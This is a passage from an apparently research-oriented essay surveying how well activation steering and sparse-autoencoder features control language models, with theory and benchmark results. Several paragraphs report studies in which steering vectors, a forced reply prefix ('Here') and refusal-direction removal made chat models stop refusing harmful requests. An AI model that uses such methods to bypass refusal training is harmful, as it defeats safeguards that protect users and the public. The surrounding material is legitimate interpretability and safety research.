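A real transformer isn't a linear map, and one nonlinear layer is enough to get around the limit. Consider an activation $(x_1,x_2,s)$ whose third coordinate is normally zero, followed by a layer that computes

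$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+s-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2+s-1),$$
$$y=(x_1-h_1+h_2,\ \ x_2+h_1-h_2).$$

When $s=0$, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are zero for inputs *a* and *b*, so the layer copies its input. Adding the fixed vector $(0,0,1)$ sets $s$ to 1, and the layer outputs the swap, $(x_2,x_1)$. The vector contains no information about *a* or *b* and only turns on a procedure already in the weights. The rank-one result therefore limits what a vector can teach a model as a single example, but it doesn't rule out a vector that activates an existing skill.

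### What a bias on every hidden unit can do

A result about biases seems to point the other way. A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, so training only the biases also adds fixed numbers to a network with frozen weights. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with one hidden layer and random frozen weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region this way. For any required accuracy and any probability below 1, a wide enough network has suitable biases with at least that probability.

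The proof starts from a small network that computes the desired function. If the random network has enough hidden units, some of them will nearly match each unit of the small network by chance. We then give every other unit a bias so low that its output is always zero, which leaves a network close to the small one. Williams and colleagues describe the required widths as "exceedingly massive" and treat the theorem as an existence result.

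In practice, much smaller widths can be enough. In one experiment, the same random network of 32,000 hidden units was given a separate set of trained biases for each of seven image classification tasks. On most of the tasks, it was about as accurate as a fully trained network of the same size, although only the biases were trained, which are 32,000 of its roughly 25 million parameters.

This doesn't contradict the rank-one limit, because the two results allow very different numbers of free choices. The proof needs to set each hidden unit's bias separately. A vector $v$ added to the residual stream shifts the input of hidden unit $j$ by $w_j\cdot v$, where $w_j$ is that unit's frozen input weights, so it changes all the units together. Each layer of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 hidden units, and a fixed vector has only 2,304 numbers with which to control them. Three features with fixed directions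 have three. A separate bias for every hidden unit in all 26 layers would have about 240,000. (Training a separate vector for each layer falls in between.)

We can estimate how much these free numbers could achieve in the linear approximation. Suppose that on each prompt one answer must beat one rival, and that these conditions on $v$ point in unrelated directions. With unlimited strength, a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that $n$ free numbers have an even chance of satisfying $2n$ such conditions. This gives:

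- 4,608 prompts for an arbitrary fixed vector,
- 6 prompts for three features chosen in advance, and
- about 50 prompts for the best of the 733 billion possible triples.

These figures are generous, since the linear approximation would fail at the strengths required. They also apply to memorizing answers, not solving new problems. A few features can do much better when the conditions are nearly the same, as they are for mentioning baseball.

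*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result for soft prompts, which are sequences of freely chosen vectors placed before the input. With a suitable soft prompt, a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function that meets a smoothness condition. The prompt works like a table of examples, and attention averages their stored answers, giving more weight to examples closer to the query. This flexibility again requires a long enough prompt, large enough vectors and a wide enough network, though the construction can trade these off against one another.

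### Prefixes and attention patterns

Prefix-tuning is another way to control a frozen model. It adds trained vectors that act like extra tokens at the start of the text in each attention layer. The main theorem in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) is that a prefix can't alter the relative attention among the content tokens and can only bias the attention layer's output.

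To see why, suppose token $i$ gives a share $\alpha_i$ of its attention to a one-token prefix. Its attention to every other token shrinks by the same factor, $1-\alpha_i$, so the proportions between those tokens stay the same. If the original output was $t_i$ and the prefix contributes a vector $p$, the new output is

$$t_i'=(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i+\alpha_i\,p.$$

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes nonetheless change attention patterns significantly in real models, and that longer prefixes change them more. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a prefix takes attention away from the content, and the bias it adds in one layer changes the inputs to the next, where the relative attention pattern can change.

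A steering vector in the residual stream avoids the theorem because it changes the inputs to attention directly. Ignoring normalization and position encodings, an attention head scores the pair of tokens $i$ and $j$ as $x_i^\top M x_j$, where $M$ is a matrix of frozen weights. If we add $v$ to every token, the score becomes

$$(x_i+v)^\top M(x_j+v)=x_i^\top Mx_j+v^\top Mx_j+\text{terms that don't depend on }j.$$

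The terms that don't depend on $j$ cancel when the model turns scores into attention weights. The remaining added term multiplies the weight on token $j$ by $e^{v^\top Mx_j}$ before the weights are rescaled, and this factor is the same for every attending token. A fixed vector can therefore make every token attend more to numbers, for instance. But it can't give each token a different new preference in the first attention layer the vector reaches.

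Whether prefixes can make a frozen model compute arbitrary functions depends on the model's weights. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a proof that transformers with prefixes can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function using one attention head and depth proportional to the sequence length. But *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset that a single-layer transformer with fixed weights can't memorize with any prompt, because two examples need different outputs for the same token and the model's outputs for that token are too closely linked to match both.

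*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives an example from a trained network. The network learned to predict flips of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly at random, and the target task was to predict flips from a mixture of just two coins. A prefix of ordinary flips can only concentrate the network's estimate around one bias, but optimal predictions for the mixture require an estimate split between two. Soft prefixes, which use freely chosen vectors in place of flips, improved the predictions but couldn't make them optimal.

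### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra and colleagues prove that steered activations almost surely differ from those any prompt could produce. Their theorem covers the usual steering vectors as well as random ones. They also consider a vector chosen so that the steered activation at one token exactly matches the activation from some other prompt. The steered and prompted activations still almost surely differ at the next token. "Almost surely" refers to the model's random initial weights, so the theorem allows exceptional models in which a match occurs.

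The theorem doesn't limit which behaviors prompts can produce, because it also applies to vectors that don't change the model's behavior. For example, adding a random vector of length one billionth would almost surely produce activations that no prompt matches exactly, but the model would almost always write the same text as before.

Mishra and colleagues found that a prompt can produce behavior similar to a steering vector's without producing similar activations. They used a steering vector to stop small chat models from refusing harmful requests, then looked for prompts with the same effect. With 32 to 64 examples of compliance in the prompt, Llama-3.2-1B also stopped refusing many requests, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples increased.

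In another test, forcing Llama-3-8B to begin its replies with the word "Here" raised the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 4% to 93%, compared with 99% under steering. A version further trained to resist attacks on its activations still refused every request when its replies began with "Here", but failed to refuse 91% under steering. So steering can succeed where one simple text attack fails. Showing that steering can produce behavior that no prompt can would require ruling out every possible prompt.

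Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can bring activations to the steered ones, which probably matters more for behavior than exact equality. Their theorem also assumes continuous numbers, while real models use rounded ones, although the team found the same pattern in a model with heavily rounded weights.

### Which limits apply to every fixed vector

The limits on fixed vectors, which also apply to fixed combinations of features, differ in how generally they hold:

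| Limit | Does it hold for every fixed vector? |
|---|---|
| It can't add information about the prompt at the layer where we add it | Yes, at any strength |
| At the final layer, it shifts the logits equally on every prompt | Yes, apart from normalization |
| In the next attention layer, it changes preferences equally for all attending tokens | Yes, if we add it at every token and ignore normalization and position encodings |
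| In middle layers, it has the same effect on every prompt | No, only to the extent that the Jacobians agree and the strength is small |
| It can't make a model swap two answers | No, this follows only if the model acts linearly or treats the vector as one example |
| No prompt produces the same activations | For almost every vector, but this doesn't limit behavior |

The limit in the first row holds because adding $v$ shifts the activations for any two prompts equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. If the activations at that layer are the same for two problems, they will still be the same after adding a fixed vector. But none of these limits rules out the possibility that adding a fixed vector in a middle layer could turn on a method the weights already contain, and so make Gemma-2-2B solve GSM8K problems it now gets wrong.

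## Which targets do selected features reach in practice?

Only experiments can show whether a few features switch on a skill like this. The simplest experiments involve no training. The experimenter picks features whose labels name the target, that do well on some score, or that are more active on examples of the target than on other text. The experimenter then adds or clamps them at a strength chosen from a short list.

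### Five hundred concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared features with other ways of controlling a model. It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two each in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Every concept was the label of a Gemma Scope feature on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written feature labels, so each concept had a designated feature.

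For each concept, the team steered the model's replies to ten everyday instructions at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and scored the method on the other five. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's three grades and runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the text, with an instruction that a language model wrote for the concept | 0.894 |
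| LoReFT | activations, through a trained low-rank change | 0.741 |
| LoRA | weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, by adding one trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | activations, by adding one vector | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | activations, by adding one decoder direction | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | the same | 0.157 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, which a reply gets for three grades of 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means between 8% and 17% of feature-steered replies scored above zero, compared with between 45% and 89% of prompted ones. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, but features scored about 0.16 on both.

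ReFT-r1 also adds one fixed vector per concept at the same layer, but it learns the vector from 144 labeled examples, and it scored more than three times as high as the features. So fixed vectors can reach many of the concepts that the features missed. Either the dictionary has no direction close enough to those vectors, or it has one and the labels led to the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues think the labels explain at least part of the gap, because automatic labeling tends to describe the particular words a feature responds to and miss more abstract concepts.

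### Topics with a matched feature

The rebuttal by Jørgensen and Hansen supports the second explanation, at least for some features. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its subject, and measured how often each feature was active in each post. They labeled a feature "baseball" if its activity predicted that tag well. The near-match with LoRA mentioned earlier held on several forums. Prompting also improved with these simpler labels and stayed ahead overall. But features scored nearly as high as prompting on including the concept, so most of the remaining gap came from fluency and following the instruction.

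In one successful reply, with an "alcohol" feature clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. In another, the model was asked to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school and, with a "dinosaur" feature clamped, suggested names for a dinosaur channel. The judge gave both replies 1.5. With a "China" feature clamped, the model answered a question about visiting Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this reply zero because it ignored the instruction.

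The better results probably owe more to the features and labels than to the choice of strength. Jørgensen and Hansen understood AxBench to use one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept. And when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. (They also used different layers and much wider SAEs, with 131,000 features.)

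Neither study measures how many concepts a dictionary covers. AxBench takes its concepts from feature labels. The rebuttal tests a tag only if some feature already matches it, which leaves at most 550 pairs across the eleven forums. It also drops tags with fewer than 50 posts, and says this may favor popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to have learned. To measure coverage, one would draw concepts without looking at the dictionary, search for the best feature for each, and report the share that pass.

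The result may not carry over to other models either. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of SAEs and failed to steer the model well.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

For the last row of the AxBench table, Wu and colleagues used the labeled examples to find, for each concept, the feature whose activity best separated text with the concept from text without it. In detection, the chance that the feature ranked a random positive passage above a random negative one rose from about 0.70 to 0.92. Surprisingly, steering got slightly worse. Linear classifiers reached 0.94 on detection, but the directions they learned scored only 0.098 for steering.

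For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal on ordinary text, and the later layers use only the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but adding to it changes nothing. Testing on ordinary text would not reveal this, because the two coordinates differ only when someone intervenes.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this and measure how much it matters. They studied four models on short-answer tasks, such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. For each selected feature, they regressed the correct answer's log-probability on the feature's activity and compared the slope with the actual effect of a small push along the feature's direction. The median effect was only 2.8 to 4.6% of the slope, depending on the model.

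In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed this. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first removal changed the activation four times as much. (Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.)

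Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) drew a similar distinction. According to the summary in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), some features mainly capture patterns in the input, while others have an effect on the output that people can recognize. A label based on the text that activates a feature describes the input patterns it captures and can easily miss its effect on the output.

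### Choosing features by their effects

The obvious remedy is to choose features by what they do. Arad and co-authors' output score rates features by their causal effect on the model's outputs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed another score. They amplify one feature and measure the change in

$$C_k(p)=-\frac1k\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j,$$

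where $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token and the sum runs over its $k$ most likely tokens. This quantity depends on how evenly the probability is spread among the leading candidates. Features that change it a lot, in either direction, are candidates for steering. The score ignores the target concept entirely, so a feature that merely scrambles the output could also do well on it.

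They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored 100 features from each on AxBench's scale.

| Features kept | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These gains are large, but they don't mean that more concepts became reachable. Each feature's target is its own label, so dropping a weak feature also drops the concept it was supposed to produce. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of top-ranked features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which inflates the last row somewhat. A fairer test would fix the list of concepts first, then have each method look for a feature for every concept. The selected features still score well below AxBench's LoRA result of about 0.64 on Gemma-2-2B, although the concepts and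 layers differ.

The same study tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features steer better. It measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then predict which new passages activate it. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance across SAEs was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active features per token (0.54) and disappeared for those with several hundred. Interpretability did not predict how much an SAE gained from feature selection. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a more interpretable feature steers better than others in the same SAE.

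Output scores tend to require a separate run of the model for each feature, which is slow for a large dictionary. Guo and colleagues use a cheaper method, based on the same linear approximation as before. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability on prompt $x$, adding feature $i$ at strength $a$ changes the average log-probability by about

$$\alpha_i=a\,d_i\cdot\mathbb{E}[g(x)].$$

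Computing $g(x)$ takes one backward pass per prompt. Multiplying the average $g(x)$ by the decoder matrix then ranks every feature in the dictionary at once.

The ranking works fairly well. In 28 comparisons among preselected features, the gradient's first choice was the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times. The discovery method's first choice was right 3 times, and the feature with the steepest regression slope only once. The gradient also predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91 to 97% of cases, against 17 to 35% for the regression. (The second range is so low partly because the regression looked only at the last token. It predicted no change for features that were inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted that as an error.)

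This method is limited because it describes the effects of small pushes. It still predicted the direction of nearly all effects when the push was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most of the actual effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. The transit-infrastructure feature made Claude mention a bridge at that same strength, so for steering this strong, a gradient can narrow the search, but the effects still have to be tested.

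### Do more features help?

Combining several features to make up for a weak one has produced only small gains. For example, in a replication of the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with Eiffel Tower features, using several features at once improved the results only marginally.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied much larger sets of features in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They tested three targets: making text positive or negative, making it less toxic, and controlling whether the model relies on the prompt or on what it has learned when the two conflict. For each target, they ranked features by how differently they behaved on positive and negative examples. They then built the steering vector by summing the top $k$ features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's average activation, with a minus sign for features that were more active on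 the negative examples.

As $k$ increased from 100 to 1,500 on Gemma-2-2B, success usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell. No ranking method kept improving over the whole range. In a separate comparison on the toxicity task, using ten times as many features lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

Extra features can hurt because irrelevant ones push the activation in unwanted directions. Like the detection scores above, the ranking can favor features that are more active on the positive examples for reasons unrelated to the target. For the toxicity task, the feature with the largest difference in average activation had a label about creativity in art and design, and the third was about medical test results. Features for anger and vulgar language came fourth and fifth.

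The top $k$ features aren't the best set of that size. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50, drew another 50 at random from the next 100 in the ranking, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these sets beat the original top 100. Ranking scores each feature separately, whereas matching pursuit would choose each new feature for what it adds to those already chosen.

Their own method is meant to make up for the splitting of concepts across features, described earlier. When a concept is split, some of its features rank highly and others don't. The method takes a high-ranking feature, finds the features in a larger pool that are most similar to it in direction, and adds them with weights proportional to their similarity. It continues down the ranking until it has $k$ features in total.

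Compared with plain ranking, this raised success on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on toxicity in Llama-2-7B, from 80.8% to 85.3%. On the larger Gemma3-12B, most gains were under two points and one result got slightly worse. Adding only the high-ranking features, without the neighbors, did worse than plain ranking, so the neighbors do contribute.

These results are only weak evidence about interventions with three or ten features, because the smallest set in the sweep had 100. A set that large could work even if no single feature was closely related to the target, according to the earlier covering calculation. Sets this large have little advantage over a plain difference of average activations on some tasks. When the prompt contradicted the model's learned knowledge, that simpler vector succeeded 60.3% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, compared with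 58.5 to 60.1% for the feature sets.

### Style and format

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests targets that AxBench leaves out, including five simple rules about the form of a reply. A program checks whether the reply obeys the rule, and a language model then checks whether it is coherent and answers the question. The prompt mentions the rule only in the prompting condition.

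Cai and colleagues steered with one SAE feature at a time, choosing the feature whose activity differed most between prompts with and without the rule. They tried three layers and five strengths on Gemma-2-9B. The table gives success rates on 200 questions, with the best result from four kinds of fixed vector for comparison.

| Rule | No steering | One SAE feature | Best fixed vector | Prompting |
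|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only lowercase letters | 0% | 84.5% | 89% | 88.5% |
| Answer in one sentence | 0% | 2.5% | 13% | 86% |
| Use no commas | 1.5% | 5% | 63.5% | 92.5% |
| End with a question | 1% | 4% | 6% | 89% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.5% |

Cai and colleagues chose the layer and steering strength on the same 200 questions they tested on, so their results slightly overstate how well steering works. Even with that advantage, a single feature was enough to produce lowercase text but almost useless for every other target.

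The likely reason is that lowercase is a property of every token, so a fixed intervention can have the same effect at every step. To end with a set phrase, the model has to write a normal answer and add the phrase only when the answer is complete. Making "Hope" more likely at every token would spoil the answer long before then. A fixed vector would have to make the model plan to end that way, which it can do when prompted.

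For the comma rule, however, a fixed vector reached 63.5%, so the SAE feature's failure isn't due to a limit on adding vectors. The dictionary may lack a suitable direction, or the selection may have missed it. Cai and colleagues tested at most one feature per layer from dictionaries of 16,384, and only 15 combinations of layer and strength, so even the zero for "Hope this helps!" doesn't prove that no SAE feature can produce it.

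In the same benchmark, the request for that ending was easy to detect in Qwen3-8B. For 650 of the 1,152 attention heads, a classifier reading that head alone could perfectly separate prompts with the request from prompts without it. Yet shifting the outputs of 48 selected heads never produced the ending.

### Instructions and tool use

Instructions about what to do are more demanding. Cai and colleagues gave models a request and a list of software tools. The right response was to call a tool, ask for missing information, or explain that no available tool could help.

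Steering with one SAE feature raised the rate at which Gemma-2-9B chose and carried out the right response from 38.7% to 46.3%. This was the best result for any activation method on that model, but prompting reached 65.7%. Because the experimenter steered toward the response that each example called for, the test measures only whether a feature can push the model toward an action already known to be right.

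In a follow-up turn, the user supplied the missing information or the missing tool, and the model then had to make the call. The intervention stayed on, so a push toward asking questions was still active when the time for questions had passed. Success in both turns rose only from 20.5% to 24%. In longer conversations with working tools, the feature raised the number of fully successful conversations from 3 to 7 out of 600. (Prompting managed 6, so this task was too hard for the model under any method.)

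Cai and colleagues also asked the model to judge whether a proposed computer command was safe. The SAE feature left accuracy at 33.8%, the same as without steering, while the best fixed vector raised it to 51.1%.

### Tone, stance and bias

Feature sets can shift the sentiment of a text to some degree. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with plain ranking, the success rate on the sentiment task rose from 38.5% to between 44% and 50% on Gemma-2-2B, depending on how they ranked the features. On Llama-2-7B, the best ranking reached 65.6%, compared with 45% for a plain difference of means.

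The evidence on bias concerns removing it. Cai and colleagues cite work by Shan and Mueller, who reduced stereotyping by switching off features associated with demographic stereotypes, while largely preserving the model's ability to recognize demographic groups. Removing a refusal direction in the small Qwen model, described earlier, also suppresses an existing behavior. This is easier than making a model express a view it doesn't already express, because the feature's activation shows where to act and how much to subtract.

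Neither AxBench nor RealControlBench measures whether selected features can make a model argue consistently for a political or moral position. AxBench gives credit for including a concept, so a reply that mentions taxation scores the same whether it supports or opposes higher taxes. A test of stance would have to check which position the model takes across questions that raise the issue in different ways.

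### Multi-step reasoning

The results for reasoning are the weakest. Cai and colleagues built their interventions from 160 problems in MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, by contrasting correct solutions from a stronger model with the steered model's attempts. They chose the settings using 60 other problems and tested on the remaining 280. Gemma-2-9B solved 141 of these without steering and 139 with the SAE feature. The feature made no difference on two harder sets of competition problems.

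The SAE feature shortened the model's reasoning by only 1%, although length should be easier to change because it is closer to a matter of style. A prompt asking for brevity shortened the reasoning by 38% but lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 43.8%. Cai and colleagues cite other work in which features controlled particular habits of reasoning, such as going back to correct a step, but making a model backtrack more often is a different target from making it reach the right answer.

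Fixed vectors did somewhat better on another model, Qwen3-8B. With the best vector, it solved 8 of 30 problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, up from 3 without steering. A different vector raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 81.4% to 84.3%. Thirty problems are too few to rely on, and none of the vectors improved the third set of problems. But these results don't rule out that a fixed vector can help a model use skills it already has. Cai and colleagues didn't test SAE features on Qwen.

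Work on simpler tasks suggests that some reasoning depends on a small number of features. Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B rules with made-up words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and looked for features that were active on nearly all prompts of this kind. They found 20 in one SAE with about 65,000 features. On problems the model had solved, removing all 20 lowered accuracy from 100% to 17.9%, while removing 20 other features with similar activity lowered it to about 92%.

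Hoang and colleagues also found that features of this kind rarely affect the output consistently. Removing the same feature changed different logits on different prompts, and the changes were mostly scattered. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, though these usually still spanned several directions. They conclude that a feature can matter to the model's behavior without offering a stable direction for steering.

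That warning is fair for targets like mentioning baseball. For the GSM8K target, we should expect a useful feature to have scattered effects, because a feature that turns on a procedure has to favor a different answer on every problem. So a search for features with recognizable, consistent effects on particular words would probably miss the ones needed for reasoning.

Guo and colleagues' gradient avoids this problem because it measures a feature's effect on each prompt's correct answer. One could run it on GSM8K problems that Gemma-2-2B repeatedly fails, rank all 16,384 features by their average effect on a correct solution, and steer with the top few on new problems. The test would have to count solved problems, because a feature might slightly raise the probability of a correct solution on every problem without ever making the model write one.

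## Why does steering harder often fail?

When a feature slightly raises the probability of a correct answer, turning it up usually helps only up to a point. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, collected 1.4 million steered replies from three small chat models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They steered with dense vectors, which are computed directly from activations instead of from a few features. A language model labeled each reply as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer addresses the prompt coherently). As the strength increased, under-steering became steadily less common and over-steering more common, and the success rate rose and then fell.

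Over the whole range of strengths, only 11% to 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. Some concepts could be steered at a wide range of strengths, but others went from under-steered to over-steered with a small increase. Surface properties such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest targets. On Gemma-2-2B, one type of vector succeeded 12% of the time on these, compared with 27% for personas and topics. This fits the poor results for most formatting rules in RealControlBench.

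### When the effect reverses

More strength can't help if the vector pushes the model the wrong way on some prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested dense vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about the personality, opinions and potentially dangerous attitudes of Llama-2-7B-chat. They computed each set's vector by averaging, over 250 questions, the difference between the activations for answers that showed the behavior and answers that didn't. They then added the vector on 500 new questions and measured how much it raised the logit of the answer showing the behavior relative to the other one.

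The average effect was positive, but on about a third of the questions the vector made the matching answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 behaviors. The team also extracted vectors using seven ways of prompting the model. These vectors were often very different, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they worked well or badly on largely the same behaviors. Whether steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behavior than on the extraction method.

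Under the linear approximation from earlier, increasing the steering strength doesn't fix this. Doubling the strength doubles every change in the logits, including those in the wrong direction, so the share of reversals stays the same. If a third of the effects are negative, the model would give the desired answer on two-thirds of the questions at very high strength and the opposite answer on the rest. That vector could not reach a 90% success threshold at any strength. Real models stop behaving linearly well below such strengths, and Braun and colleagues used a single strength for most experiments, so they didn't test this prediction.

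They did find two warning signs in the training examples. The first is disagreement between the individual activation differences that make up the vector. Suppose these differences have length one and an average cosine of $c$ with each other. With many examples, their average has a cosine of only about $\sqrt c$ with a typical one of them, which is 0.2 when $c=0.04$. The second is overlap. If we project the activations onto the steering vector, the separation between the two groups is

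$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group along that line. Behaviors with more agreement and a larger $d'$ had larger effects and fewer reversals. This is a correlation in one model on multiple-choice questions, but both numbers are available before any steering.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports another predictor for dense vectors that takes little compute. It multiplies the steering direction by the matrix that turns final activations into logits, then measures the resulting weight on the target token. Across concepts, the rank correlation between this measure and steerability was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The measure suits targets with a characteristic word, so I expect it to miss vectors that trigger a procedure.

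Fan and colleagues compared the model's activations with and without steering at tokens up to the sixth, and trained a classifier to predict the finished reply's label from this comparison. For one type of vector, its macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over the three labels, was about 0.72 on concepts it hadn't seen. Random guessing would score a third or less. So the activations in the first few tokens are often different when a steered reply is going to fail, and Fan and colleagues used this to find good steering strengths without generating every reply in full.

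Some behaviors may also need more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many dense directions it takes to both produce and suppress refusals. One was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but even five didn't reliably control refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything. Success with one kind of refusal is therefore a poor guide to the other, even though the two can read almost identically.

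### What strength costs

A vector that pushes the right way on every prompt can still do too much damage. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) first set a limit on performance loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The experiment used dense vectors to steer seven behaviors, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both up and down in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes 56 cases. In each case, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect within the limit, then tested that strength unchanged on new questions.

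| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength above zero | Effect and budget both held on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest budget, the effect on behavior held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from lost ability. But the 1-point test is also hard to pass for statistical reasons, as Raj acknowledges. An intervention passes only if the lower confidence bound on its accuracy change stays within the budget. Suppose an intervention changes 6% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the lower bound is a drop of slightly more than one point, so it fails.

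A budget also protects only the abilities it measures. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, which wasn't one of the protected benchmarks, fell by 10 points on average, though each test used only 64 problems and most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. The effects on two-choice questions also didn't always carry over to free writing. There, steering sycophancy up or down worked as intended, but steering hallucination in either direction slightly increased it.

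For SAE features, the clearest evidence comes from a single refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped this feature to make the model refuse more unsafe requests. They compared clamping with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety.

| | No steering | Safety prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
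|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased correct refusals by about 5 percentage points but lowered GSM8K accuracy by 34 points. The model never refused a benchmark question, so the lost accuracy isn't just over-refusal. The direction must interfere with something the model uses for arithmetic and factual recall. Part of the problem is that the clamp stays on for every prompt, though only unsafe ones need it. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work on conditional steering, which intervenes only when the prompt seems to need it.

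The refusal rates in the table come from only one benchmark. On another, the safety prompt made the model refuse 55% of safe requests, more than the feature did at either setting.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) also used SAE features, but several at once. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a request such as "be funny" and automatically chooses the features and their values. The models had to reason through 171 MMLU questions while showing one of 14 behaviors. On Llama-3.1-8B, Auto Steer scored 3.34 for behavior, compared with 2.98 for asking in the prompt. But accuracy was 46% instead of 66%, and coherence was 2.2 instead of 4.6 on a five-point scale. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 lost less accuracy, scoring 73% instead of 87%.

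The damage was worst for behaviors that are out of place in exam answers. Steering the smaller model toward humor cut its accuracy to 32%. Sprejer and colleagues argue that the steering mechanism caused the damage, rather than the behaviors, since prompting for the same behaviors did not lower accuracy. But the prompts barely changed the behavior (the score was already 2.78 without any request), so the comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion. Auto Steer also ran at only one setting per behavior, and a weaker setting might have given a better trade-off between behavior and accuracy. On the smaller model, combining Auto Steer with prompting gave a stronger behavior and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone, which suggests that Auto Steer's choice of features and values was far from the best available.

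*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods across many strengths on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using concepts from the same source as AxBench. Most of the activation methods used dense vectors or learned changes, and two used single SAE features. The paper plots how strongly each method expressed the concept against its average side effects on eleven measures of fluency, ability and safety. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also causing larger side effects. Concept expression and side effects generally rose together as strength increased.

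The ranking depends somewhat on how one weights the eleven measures. Some weak interventions improved abilities they weren't aimed at, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. Side effects therefore depend on both the direction and the strength of the steering.

### Crowded directions

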